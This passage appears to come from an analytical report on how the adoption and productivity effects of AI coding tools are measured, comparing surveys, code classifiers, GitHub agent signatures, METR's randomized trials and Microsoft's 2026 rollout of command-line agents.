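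*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports on the international version of the executive survey, which covered nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. It found that 69% of firms used AI and that the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. A firm can therefore count as an adopter while AI does little of its work.

Workers sometimes adopt AI before their employers do. In the Census supplement, 23% of firms reported that workers used AI in their tasks, while 18% reported using it in a business function. Those 23% employ 41% of the workforce, and 41% of workers report using generative AI. The share employed at these firms should be clearly higher than the share who use AI, because few firms can have a workforce in which everyone uses it, so employers are probably unaware of some of their workers' use.

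The Real-Time Population Survey, by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, asks a nationally representative sample "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The question doesn't specify a time period. In November 2025, 40.7% of workers said yes, 35.2% had used it at least once in the previous week, and 12% had used it every day that week. Any comparison with a vendor's count of monthly or daily active users depends on which of these three rates is used.

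Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do*, measure AI use task by task instead of asking a single yes-or-no question. They look up the ten most important tasks of each respondent's occupation in a government database, then ask which of them the person regularly does and which of those they used AI to help with. This gives an adoption rate for each task among the people who do it. For programming, this is the right denominator because it includes a scientist who writes code and leaves out a software manager who doesn't. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a summary of the results, describes adoption as wide but shallow. More than 40% of tasks have an adoption rate of at least 20%, but less than 3% have a rate of at least 50%.

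Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and DORA, a Google research program on software delivery, each run a well-known survey of developers. Both rely on volunteers rather than random samples, which matters a great deal because enthusiasts like to talk about AI. If half of all programmers used AI and users were twice as likely as non-users to answer, a survey would find that 67% used it. The Census Bureau's low response rate could cause the same distortion.

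Better sampling can't correct for survey respondents who use AI without knowing it. EIG (2026), a US policy research group, points out that a vendor may build AI into specialized software without its users noticing, so they answer no when asked whether they use AI. Coding agents are hard to use without knowing it, but a programmer could easily overlook AI-based autocomplete.

### Recognizing AI from the code itself

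In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) estimated AI use by training a classifier to judge whether a person or an AI had written a given Python function (a self-contained block of code). This method does not rely on surveys or signatures.

Such a classifier needs examples with known authors. The human examples were functions that programmers wrote in 2018, before capable AI tools existed, plus some later code known to be human. To produce the AI examples, the researchers had one language model describe each human function in English and a second model write a function from that description. Both functions in a pair did the same job, so the classifier had to learn differences in style. Using two models mattered because a single model might have carried traces of the original code into its rewrite.

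On functions it hadn't seen, the classifier's area under the ROC curve was 0.964. This means that, given a random AI-written function and a random human-written one, it rates the AI-written one as more likely to be AI about 96% of the time. The researchers then applied it to 31 million functions from 2019 to 2024, covering all the US users they could identify and samples of 2,000 programmers per quarter in each of five other countries.

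| Country | Estimated share of Python functions written by AI, end of 2024 |
|---|---|
| United States | 30.1% |
| Germany | 24.3% |
| France | 23.2% |
| India | 21.6% |
| Russia | 15.4% |
| China | 11.7% |

The low figures are the most sensitive to classification errors. If the classifier recognized 90% of AI functions but also flagged 5% of human ones, a measured share of 30% would correspond to a true share of (30 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 29%. A measured 11.7% would correspond to 7.9%, about a third lower. The estimated US share was about 0% in 2020, which suggests that false alarms on older code are not a serious problem. They could be more common in 2024 code, because programmers who read a lot of AI code may have begun to write like it. China's figure also leaves out work on Gitee, a rival to GitHub that many programmers there use.

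These percentages measure how much of the code AI wrote, not how many programmers use it. The US figure would be 30% whether every programmer let AI write 30% of their functions or, if all were equally productive, 30% of programmers let it write everything. The method can also detect autocomplete and pasted chatbot answers, which leave no signature. But the data end in 2024, before coding agents were common, and a classifier trained on the models of that time may miss code from newer ones.

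Daniotti and colleagues compared each programmer with themselves over time and found that a rise to 30% AI use was associated with 2.4% more commits per quarter. They estimate that the US spends $400 billion to $600 billion a year on wages for programming tasks, and took 2.4% of that to value the increase at $9.6 billion to $14.4 billion a year. This calculation assumes that the value of programming work rises in proportion to the number of commits. Activity bias may also inflate the 2.4%, and the researchers say they did not design the comparison to identify causes.

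The version published in *Science* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) covers 160,097 developers and puts the US share at 29%, with a shrinking lead over other countries. The estimated gain in output is now 3.6%. According to the Complexity Science Hub (2026), the Vienna institute where several of the researchers work, this gain came from experienced developers, and early-career developers showed no significant benefit. In the earlier version, newcomers to GitHub had used AI for 41% of their code and the most experienced users for 28%. The developers who used AI most were thus not the ones who gained most, so adoption rates would be a poor guide to who benefited.

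### Signatures that agents leave behind

Outsiders can look for explicit marks of agent use. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, compiled 196 rules for detecting 63 tools. One rule searches for a file called CLAUDE.md, which holds instructions for Claude Code. Others look for commits that list an agent as co-author, branches whose names start with "copilot/", or pull requests with the label "codex". The researchers also read each project's ignore list, which names files to keep out of the shared repository. The list can therefore reveal an agent's configuration file that isn't in the repository.

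They applied the rules to 128,018 GitHub projects in February 2026 and estimated that 22.2% to 28.7% had used an agent. A rerun in April on nearly the same projects gave 26.5% to 32.9%. The April figures show how the two ends of the range come about:

- Of 127,670 projects, 18,768 had agent files or named them in an ignore list.
- Of the remaining 108,902, another 15,015 had no such files but did have marked commits. Adding the two groups gives 33,783 projects, or 26.5%.
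- Among the projects with agent files, only 64.7% also had marked commits. If marked commits reveal the same fraction of users among projects without files, the 15,015 represent 15,015 / 0.647, or about 23,200 users. This brings the total to about 42,000, or 32.9%.

The higher estimate resembles the way ecologists estimate a fish population from two catches, and like that method, it is reliable only if the two methods of detection are independent. A programmer who hides agent files is probably also more likely to switch off signatures, so even the higher estimate may be too low. But some projects with an agent file and no marked commits may have tried an agent once and dropped it. Counting them as active users whose commits went undetected makes the estimate too high.

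False positives are a minor problem. Two researchers manually checked about 400 flagged files, 400 commits and 400 pull requests, and found 8 clear errors among the commits and 1 among the pull requests. They had already excluded CONVENTIONS.md, a file name that the agent Aider recommends, because many projects use it for rules meant for people.

The denominator includes only projects with at least 10 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark), 100 commits, 5,000 lines of code, and recent activity. These filters exclude class exercises and abandoned experiments, along with the vast majority of GitHub. Each project counts once, whether it has one contributor or a thousand, and a single marked commit since January 2025 is enough to count it as an adopter. Because old commits stay in the history, this measure mostly can't fall when projects stop using agents, whereas the Census Bureau's can fall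 when a firm stops using AI for two weeks.

New projects use agents far more than older ones. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) applied the same rules to 12,794 projects created after August 2025 and estimated adoption at 71.8% to 76.2%. Among the adopters, 41% had agent marks on more than a fifth of their commits, about twice the proportion among older projects.

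The three-quarters figure probably overstates how many new software projects use agents. A new project entered the sample only if it reached 100 commits and 5,000 lines within about seven months, which is much easier with an agent. Suppose that people start 500 projects with agents and 500 without, and that 60% of the first group but only 20% of the second grow large enough in time. The sample would then contain 300 projects with agents and 100 without, a rate of 75% when the true rate is 50%. Many of the new projects are also tools for AI agents, and people who make such tools are unusually likely to use agents. The difference between old and new projects is still too large to dismiss, but some of it comes from how projects enter the sample.

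*AIDev*, a dataset by Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026), collects individual pull requests instead of projects. The version they describe contains 932,791 pull requests by five agents, from 72,189 developers, up to August 1, 2025. A later version contains 7.7 million from six agents, up to March 2026. Researchers can use the dataset to study what agents' pull requests contain and how reviewers respond, but not to compute an adoption rate, because it leaves out developers who don't use agents.

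The roughly eightfold growth between versions also doesn't measure growth in use, because the later version includes an extra agent and the way agents work changed. According to Robbes and colleagues, Claude Code's normal workflow didn't include pull requests until the end of September 2025, although by their count it was already the most widely adopted agent. A programmer who had used it every day for months could first appear in pull-request data after a software update.

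### Hidden users among the apparent non-users

An unmarked project may belong to someone who doesn't use AI or someone who hides it. Claude Code has a setting that turns off its signature, and Robbes and colleagues found instruction files that forbid the agent to sign commits. About 20% of the projects with agent files kept all of them out of the repository, and more than 40% of the projects with any sign of an agent had no marked commits. These figures cover only detectable projects, so they exclude those whose developers turn off signatures and keep the agent's files on a separate machine.

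Hidden users also distort comparisons of output. Suppose agent users merge 7.5 pull requests a week and would merge 6 without the agent, a gain of 25%. A researcher compares them with otherwise similar programmers who show no traces of AI, but a quarter of that group also uses an agent. The comparison group then averages 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 7.5 = 6.375 pull requests a week, and the measured gain falls to 18%. The error could go the other way if the hidden users were weaker programmers than the visible ones.

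Private repositories are a larger gap, since they hold most commercial software and public searches miss them completely. Hobbyists can adopt a new agent the day it comes out, while a bank may need a year to approve it but can then give it to thousands of programmers at once. Public data therefore can't even show whether adoption is higher or lower in private code than in public code.

### Merge rates across model upgrades

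Signatures sometimes name the model as well as the agent, which lets researchers study whether a better model helps. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used the temporary withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 to do this. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026, and on June 12 a US export control directive forced the company to withdraw it from all customers. Before access returned on July 1, most of its users moved to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 10.8 percentage points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a test in which models fix problems taken from real software projects.

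Hua followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days and compared them with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. The outcome was whether a pull request was merged within seven days. The regression has fixed effects for developers and days, plus terms for the Fable 5 users in each period:

merged (1 or 0) = *aᵢ* + *bₜ* + *β₀* × (before release) + *β₁* × (first access) + *β₃* × (access restored) + error

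The suspension is the baseline, so the estimated effect of having Fable 5 is the average of *β₁* and *β₃*, which is 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). As a check, *β₀* compares two periods in which nobody had Fable 5, so it should be near zero. Its estimate of −2.6 points (−6.2 to +1.1) is compatible with zero but larger in magnitude than the estimated effect, which suggests the data are noisy.

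Hua also compared developers' pull requests in the week before and the week after they switched models at five ordinary upgrades in 2026. The merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). Over six upgrades, the number of pull requests merged per week rose by 2.4% relative to developers who didn't switch (−4.9% to +10.2%). In these upgrades, the new model scored 5 to 18 points higher on the benchmark.

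The study's title overstates its evidence. The merge rate could have risen by at most 5.5 points, because the developers who switched already merged 94.5% of their pull requests within a week, and 84% of these developers merged every one. The weekly count has no such limit, but its interval includes a gain of 10%, which many employers would pay for. Hua's results do make a large, immediate increase in merged work unlikely.

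The sample is also narrow. Only about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests name the model in their description, and during the suspension only 84 of the Fable 5 users opened a pull request that mentioned Claude at all. When Hua repeated the analysis with all the developers' pull requests, the estimate was 0.5 points (−2.3 to +3.3). That agrees with the main result, but Fable 5 was named in only a small part of this larger set, so a real effect would be hard to detect.

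A more basic limit is that pull requests on public GitHub are often merged without anyone else's approval. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, developers merged 95% of their own, 90% had no approval from anyone else, and the typical one was merged in under half an hour. For these developers, merging meant that they were satisfied with their own work. A merge rate can show that people throw away a model's code, but not that the model finishes in ten minutes what used to take an hour, since the pull request is merged either way. The rate also doesn't reflect how hard the tasks are, and Hua suspects that developers mostly hand over work that the older model could already do.

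Rankings of models by merge rate are even less informative, because merge rates also depend on who chose each model. When Hua pooled pull requests from seven days in July and August, those naming Opus 4.8 were merged 2.6 percentage points more often than those naming Fable 5. Among pull requests by the same developer in the same repository, the gap fell to 0.9 points and was no longer statistically significant. Agents also differ in when their pull requests are opened. Robbes and colleagues cite merge rates from October 2025 of 86.6% for OpenAI's Codex and 63.2% for GitHub's Copilot. Codex users tend to revise the work in private before opening a pull request, while Copilot opens a draft early and revises it in public. When drafts were excluded, Copilot's rate was 93.1%.

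### Non-users and their reasons

Surveys are better than any log for studying people who don't use AI. At the end of 2025, 37% of US firms in the information sector used AI, compared with 8% in accommodation and food services. The Census Bureau can calculate these rates because its survey also includes firms that don't use AI. An employer can identify its own non-users by checking its logs against a staff list, but it can't tell from those records why they don't use AI. A programmer may be banned from using an agent, may have tried one and found it slower, or may maintain a system that the agent handles badly. The log is empty in all three cases, so the employer would need a follow-up question to distinguish them.

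A survey counts each person once. A programmer who uses Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot is an active user in three companies' statistics, and adding those together would overstate adoption. Workers can also report in a survey that they use personal accounts, which their employer's records miss, though some will not report it if their employer forbids it.

Surveys can also ask about plans. In April 2026, about 18% of businesses used AI, and responses to the Census survey implied that about 22% would by the fall. The actual rate in late September and early October was 24.6%, so businesses had slightly underestimated how soon they would adopt it.

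## Randomized trials and self-reports of time saved

A randomized trial estimates how much AI users would have produced without AI by letting chance decide who may use the tool, or on which tasks. Even accurate counts of users don't show this. If the invented company described earlier had assigned access to its agent at random, the groups with and without access would have had similar shares of fast programmers, slow programmers, and programmers with a product launch ahead of them, so the analyst would not have had to assume parallel trends or measure how busy anyone was.

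Random assignment doesn't improve a poor measure of output, though, and the result applies only to the kinds of people and tasks in the trial. The groups also stop being comparable if people drop out because of the group they were assigned to. Trials of AI coding tools have had all of these problems.

### Field experiments with autocomplete

Cui and colleagues combined trials with telemetry in field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 firm. They randomized which developers got access to GitHub Copilot, which was an autocomplete tool at the time, and measured output from the companies' own records. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that completed tasks rose by 26% across 4,867 developers. It also cites separate results by Cui and colleagues, in which weekly pull requests rose by 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5% to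 8.7% at Accenture.

*One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), a case study of a one-person software team, describes the gain in speed as concentrated among junior developers, with little or no measurable gain for senior developers who knew their codebase.

A trial that randomizes access to a tool measures the effect of access, which can differ from the effect of use because some people never open the tool. Usage logs show how many people do use it, so researchers can estimate the effect of use as well. Suppose the group with access merges 8% more pull requests than the group without, but only 40% of its members use the tool. If access affects output only through use, the average gain among users is about 8 / 0.40 = 20%. If 10% of the other group used the tool anyway, access raised use by only 30 percentage points, and the gain is about 8 / 0.30 = 27%. Comparing users with non-users within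 the group that had access would reintroduce selection bias, because people in that group chose whether to use the tool.

The weak point of these experiments is the outcome measure. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) object in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that AI can raise the number of pull requests by leading people to split their work into smaller pieces. Laboratory experiments avoid this by giving everyone the same task, but the task may be unrealistic. In one of the best-known, Peng and colleagues found that developers built a very basic web server about 56% faster with AI. Language models' training data probably contains many similar programs.

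### METR's trial in early 2025

Becker and Rush's team at METR designed a trial that used real work but defined each task in advance. They recruited 16 experienced developers, who on average had worked on their open-source project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real pieces of work, such as bugs to fix or features to add, that should take no more than two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then flipped a simulated coin for each task. If it came up one way, the developer could use any AI tool, or none. If it came up the other way, the developer had to do without generative AI, including autocomplete. The developer finished the task, sent it through the project's normal review, made the changes the reviewer asked for,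 and reported the time spent before and after review. The researchers estimated:

effect = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI disallowed) − 1

The tasks were defined before they were randomly assigned, so AI could not inflate the result by changing how developers divided up their work. Randomizing tasks instead of people also let each developer contribute to both sides of the comparison, which is valuable in a trial with only 16 people.

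The developers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025, 136 of them with AI allowed. When they used AI, it was mostly Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer on average, before any adjustment. Judging by the developers' forecasts, those tasks happened to be slightly harder. After adjusting for that, Becker and colleagues estimated a 19% slowdown, although nobody had predicted a slowdown on average.

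| Source of the estimate | Change in completion time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | −38% |
| The developers, before the tasks | −24% |
| The developers, after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% (interval +2% to +39%) |

Screen recordings show that when AI was allowed, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting and reviewing. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

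When AI was allowed, developers produced 47% more lines of code for each hour of work they had forecast. Those tasks took 19% more time, so developers produced 1.47 / 1.19 = 1.24 times as many lines per hour worked. An employer who counted lines would therefore have concluded that AI made developers 24% more productive, even though they took longer to finish the work. Some of the extra lines may have been useful, and the researchers found mixed evidence on whether AI led developers to do more than the task required.

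The researchers examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI, and so presumably used it where it didn't help.
- They knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them down more on tasks they were more familiar with.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI's output was unreliable.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked.

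They also found evidence against several ways the trial itself might have caused the slowdown. For example, developers broke the ban on AI in only 3 of 54 recordings, and those who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as those who had not.

Time is a better outcome measure than lines of code, but the developers reported it themselves and knew which tasks allowed AI. The recordings provided a partial check. The setting is a larger limit, since few programmers work mainly on huge codebases they have known for five years. Becker and colleagues consider their results compatible with large speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, and expected better models to help even in the setting they studied.

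### The gap between belief and measurement

The developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20% when it had added 19%, an error of about 40 percentage points. They could still tell long tasks from short ones, as their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI allowed and 0.59 without.

That difference is unusually hard to judge because a developer can do a task for the first time only once. Effort may be part of the explanation. Some developers found work with AI less effortful even if it was slower, and an hour of reading an agent's output may feel shorter than an hour of hard thinking. Becker and colleagues considered whether developers were slower because they traded speed for ease, and found the evidence unclear.

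An error of 40 points is larger than most gains reported in surveys, so even a confident and sincere answer doesn't establish that a programmer is faster. But the 40-point figure isn't a reliable correction for every survey, because it comes from a study with 16 participants, and METR knows of no other study that had collected self-reports and experimental results from the same people on the same measure.

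### Why the follow-up failed as a measurement

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. Six months later, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the trial's data gave an unreliable signal, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI.

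Ten of the original developers returned, and METR recruited 47 others from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. Together they supplied more than 800 tasks, which METR (2026) randomized as before.

| Group | Change in completion time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16 developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
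| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The original group took 19% more time on tasks with AI in the first trial and an estimated 18% less in the follow-up, although Michels and colleagues describe the group's estimate as essentially unchanged. Both intervals in the follow-up include zero, so neither result alone rules out that AI made no difference.

The randomization still worked, but developers chose which tasks to submit to it. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber.

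A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if developers withhold a few tasks. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two. Over all ten, it saves 4 + 18 = 22 hours out of 100, or 22%. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial will show a saving of 5%, even with perfect randomization and timing.

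Some developers also left tasks unfinished when those tasks were randomly assigned to be done without AI. One developer finished none of them. The completed tasks in the group without AI are therefore no longer a random sample of the tasks submitted. If developers gave up on the most tedious ones, the remaining tasks would make working without AI look faster than it was.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money if they turned down the trial or held back a task they dreaded. METR thinks higher expectations of AI mattered more, but it can't separate the two effects. The two trials are also harder to compare because the pay changed along with the AI tools.

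Records of time spent on tasks had also become unreliable, because a developer can start an agent on one task and work on something unrelated until it finishes. If two tasks run side by side for an hour and the developer reports an hour for each, the records show two hours of work when only one has passed. If the developer reports only the minutes spent typing instructions, the records may show far too little time.

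METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the speedup for these developers, because the missing people and tasks were those with the highest expected gains from AI. This is probably right, but it relies on developers' expectations, which in the first trial were wrong even about the direction of the effect. The case for a lower bound is stronger for tasks expected to take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, since only a very large error could reverse the expected saving. Other problems could bias the estimate in either direction. For example, developers reported differences in the quality of the finished work, and some wrote more tests or documentation under one condition than the other.

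The second trial is therefore a reason not to apply the 19% slowdown to later tools, but it doesn't provide a reliable replacement estimate.

### Experiments with newer agents

METR considered several new designs, including paying more for shorter, more intensive experiments and randomizing AI access by person instead of by task. Randomizing by person would stop participants from choosing tasks with the random assignment in mind, but people would be more likely to refuse to take part, since some would have to give up AI completely. This design would also need more participants to detect the same effect, because programmers differ widely from one another.

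METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on November 30, avoids the problem by giving every participant AI. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes an AI model (trains an existing model further on new data). Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times (8 / 4.4).

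In the pilot, nobody could withhold a task or had to work by hand. But the pilot compared two models, so its figure of 1.8 isn't comparable with the 19% from 2025, which came from comparing AI with no AI. A script's running time is also an unusually clear target. An agent can repeatedly change the script and time it, but it can't test in the same way whether the maintainers of an old project will like its design.

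The result doesn't contradict Hua's finding of no clear increase in merged pull requests among developers who switched to higher-scoring models, because the number they merge each week also depends on how they use the time they save.

Finishing sooner may also have drawbacks later. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared separate groups of people in an online study and found that coding agents improved accuracy on an initial programming task but left users with a worse understanding of the code. When participants then had to extend the code, the agents did not improve accuracy. Users still preferred having them. Asking users only about the first task, or only about their preferences, would have given a more favorable picture than the whole experiment does.

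### Estimating time saved from transcripts

Because working without AI has become so costly, one of METR's researchers tried to estimate the savings from records that already existed. METR analyzed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff generated in January 2026. For each person and day, the researcher calculated:

time savings factor = (estimated time without AI) / (estimated time with AI)

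For the numerator, one language model summarized each transcript and another estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same successful output. The researcher told the second model to count failed work, abandoned work, and time spent setting up the agents as zero. The denominator came from counting the ten-minute windows of the day in which the person typed at least one message. A window counted once even if the person was directing three agents in it.

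This method handles parallel agents better than the stopwatch in METR's trial, but it can miss reading time. If someone types a message at 10:00, studies the agent's changes for half an hour and replies at 10:36, the method counts two 10-minute windows for 36 minutes of work.

The seven people's factors ranged from about 1.5 to about 13. The person with the highest factor averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once on active days, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Running agents in parallel may well save time, but people may also start extra agents on work that matters less.

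METR calls the factors a soft upper bound on the true gain. When it checked the model's estimates against 34 human estimates, they usually agreed to within a factor of two or three, and the model's were mostly higher. The correlation was 0.83 on a logarithmic scale. This isn't directly comparable to the 0.46 that Anthropic reported for Claude's estimates of software tasks, because Anthropic compared Claude's estimates with the time developers had recorded, whereas METR compared its model's with people's guesses about work they hadn't done by hand. Several staff members also estimated their own speedups over a few days, and every estimate was below the figure calculated from their transcripts.

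Some of the work would never have been done without AI. This was true of the equivalent of 3.5 pull requests in a sample of eight from one person, and they accounted for about 47% of the estimated time without AI. The transcripts also omit everything people did without Claude Code. METR gives the example of someone who codes four times as fast with the agent for four hours and spends the other four in meetings. That day's work would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours without AI, so the factor for the whole day is 20 / 8 = 2.5.

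### Why time saved on chosen tasks overstates the gain

Even 2.5 is too high as a measure of what the employer gains, because people choose different work once AI makes some of it faster. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) analyzes this with a model of how people divide their time among tasks. A companion note from METR (2026) applies the model to an engineer who spends four hours a day writing documents and four hours on pull requests, with each document or pull request taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents, and the engineer keeps splitting the day equally. Output goes from 4 documents and 4 pull requests to 4 documents and 8 pull requests.

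There are three ways to calculate the gain:

- *On the old tasks*, the engineer's former workload took 8 hours and would now take 4 + 2 = 6. The gain is 8 / 6 − 1 = 33%.
- *On the new tasks*, the current workload takes 8 hours and would have taken 4 + 8 = 12 without AI. The gain is 12 / 8 − 1 = 50%.
- *In value*, the answer depends on how much the extra pull requests are worth. METR supposes that value is the square root of documents times pull requests, which rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) = 5.66, a gain of 41%.

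The gain in value lies between the gains measured on the old and new workloads. The old-workload figure is too low because it leaves out the benefit of shifting time toward what AI does well, and the new-workload figure is too high because it includes tasks the engineer would have skipped before AI and counts them at the full hours they would have taken then. The range widens the more AI speeds up a task. If a pull request took five hours before AI and one hour afterward, the gain would be 67% on the old workload, 124% in value and 200% on the new workload.

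Transcripts show only the part of the new workload that people gave to AI. Some of it may consist of what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because they take so little effort with AI. These tasks can account for many hours of estimated time savings while adding little value.

The same objection applies to Anthropic's estimate of economy-wide gains, which extends time savings measured in conversations to whole categories of work. A translator may work five times faster on the paragraphs pasted into Claude, but those could be the easy ones. If people use AI only for the parts of a category where it helps most, the overall gain could be small even when the savings on observed tasks are large.

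METR's ranking assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time accordingly. The early-2025 trial is direct evidence against that assumption. A developer who wrongly thinks AI is faster will give it work it does badly, and the gain on the new tasks could be smaller than on the old ones. The upper bound is therefore less certain than the algebra alone would imply.

### What workers report

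Surveys of satisfaction are the dominant measure in research on developer productivity, according to a systematic review cited in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026). Researchers also disagree about what to measure. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 indicators of productivity and related outcomes in the literature, but a typical study used five. Two studies can therefore both report that AI "improves productivity" without sharing any indicators.

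Averages can also hide disagreement within one company. *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and Williams, 2026) collected 2,989 survey responses from developers at the bank BNY Mellon and found conflicting views on how useful AI tools were. From 11 interviews, it identified six factors that matter to productivity, including long-term ones that a question about hours saved this week would miss.

METR (2026) tried to improve the questions by asking about speed and value separately. It surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. The median reported value of their work with AI was 1.4 to 2 times its value without AI, depending on the wording of the question.

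The theory predicts a gap in that direction. METR gives the example of an academic who spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to make a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so the speedup is 3.9 times, although the website may have added very little to the research.

Questions about value remove one source of exaggeration but are harder to answer. In one version, respondents estimated how many months they would have needed to match last month's work without AI, and in another, what fraction of that month's value they would have produced without it. Someone who answers "two months" to the first should answer "half" to the second. The answers were noticeably inconsistent, which suggests that many people didn't have a firm number in mind.

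On one of the value questions, respondents estimated a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The 1.3 is a recalled figure for a month in the middle of METR's first trial, when AI was slowing down the trial's developers. Both results can be right, because the survey covered different people doing different work. But 1.3 is also close to the speedup those developers had forecast. They expected to take 24% less time, which means working 1 / 0.76 = 1.32 times as fast.

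The sample was far from random. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code, and METR paid about 70% of the respondents. People who used AI more reported larger gains, which could be because AI helped them more or because enthusiasm for AI affected both how much they used it and how they answered.

METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the perception gap, or they may have overcorrected for it. AI may also have fewer uses in their work. METR leans weakly toward the first explanation.

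METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. Two had public work that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains. A third seemed to have agents producing an impressive amount of work, but METR suspected that the speed or quantity of the work had increased more than its value. To get better answers, METR recommends surveying managers and productivity researchers, who are more used to judging what an employee's output is worth to the company.

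## Microsoft's 2026 rollout of command-line agents

In January 2026 Microsoft began a broad rollout of command-line coding agents to its engineers. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, published in July by Emerson Murphy-Hill, Jenna Butler and Alexandra Savelieva of Microsoft, followed tens of thousands of those engineers until the end of April. Microsoft did not assign the agents at random, so the study can't separate their effect from other causes as cleanly as a randomized trial could. But the researchers had a staff list, so they knew who could have used an agent and didn't.

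The engineers could choose between two agents that take typed instructions in a terminal window. Copilot CLI comes from GitHub, which Microsoft owns, while Microsoft has to buy Claude Code from Anthropic. All engineers could get Copilot CLI, at first as a preview. Claude Code went to selected divisions and individuals from late 2025. LeadDev's *Why Microsoft engineers are using Claude Code* (2026) names two groups: the CoreAI team, which had tested it for months, and Experiences and Devices, the division behind Windows and Microsoft 365, whose engineers Microsoft had asked to install it.

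Microsoft's engineers had already used other forms of Copilot in their code editors for several years, so the study estimates what command-line agents add to those tools, not the effect of using AI compared with using none.

### Who tried Copilot CLI and who kept using it

Murphy-Hill and colleagues limited their adoption analysis to Copilot CLI and to software engineers for whom it was the only approved command-line agent. They excluded two large divisions with broad access to Claude Code, everyone else who held or had lost a Claude Code license, and anyone who had used Copilot CLI before January 5. Every remaining engineer could have started using it that day, so a missing record means that the engineer didn't use the tool. On GitHub, by contrast, developers may have used an agent on a project that has no mark of one.

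The researchers gave each engineer one row of data per week until the week of first use, and estimated how the odds of starting that week varied with the engineer's circumstances. The model has separate terms for each week and each broad division. Engineers who started using the tool counted as retained if they used it on at least 5 of the first 14 days. The table compares the odds with those of engineers who lacked that characteristic. "Skip-level peers" are engineers who report to the same manager's manager, and the figures for colleagues refer to their use in the previous 14 days.

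| Characteristic | Odds of first use | Odds of retention |
|---|---|---|
| More than a quarter of skip-level peers used it | +216% | +66% |
| Direct manager used it | +82% | +22% |
| At least a quarter of regular code-review partners used it | +54% | Similar increase |
| Used Copilot in an editor on 60 or more days in the previous 13 weeks | +83% | Between −12% and −15% |
| Created two or more pull requests a week before the rollout | +34% | +31% |

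A 216% increase in the odds multiplies the odds, not the probability, by 3.16. Suppose an engineer with no exposed peers has a 2% chance of starting to use the tool in a given week. The odds are 0.02 / 0.98 = 0.0204. Multiplying them by 3.16 gives 0.0645, a probability of 6.1%. If those chances held for 16 weeks, 28% of engineers with the 2% weekly chance and 63% of those with the 6.1% chance would have tried the tool.

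Engineers who already used Copilot in an editor were more likely to try the command-line version but less likely to keep using it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that these engineers had a familiar tool to go back to. Selection could also explain the difference, since engineers who had ignored Copilot for months may have tried the new version only because they had a particular task for it. In either case, a manager who counted first uses would have overestimated how many existing Copilot users would stay with the command-line version.

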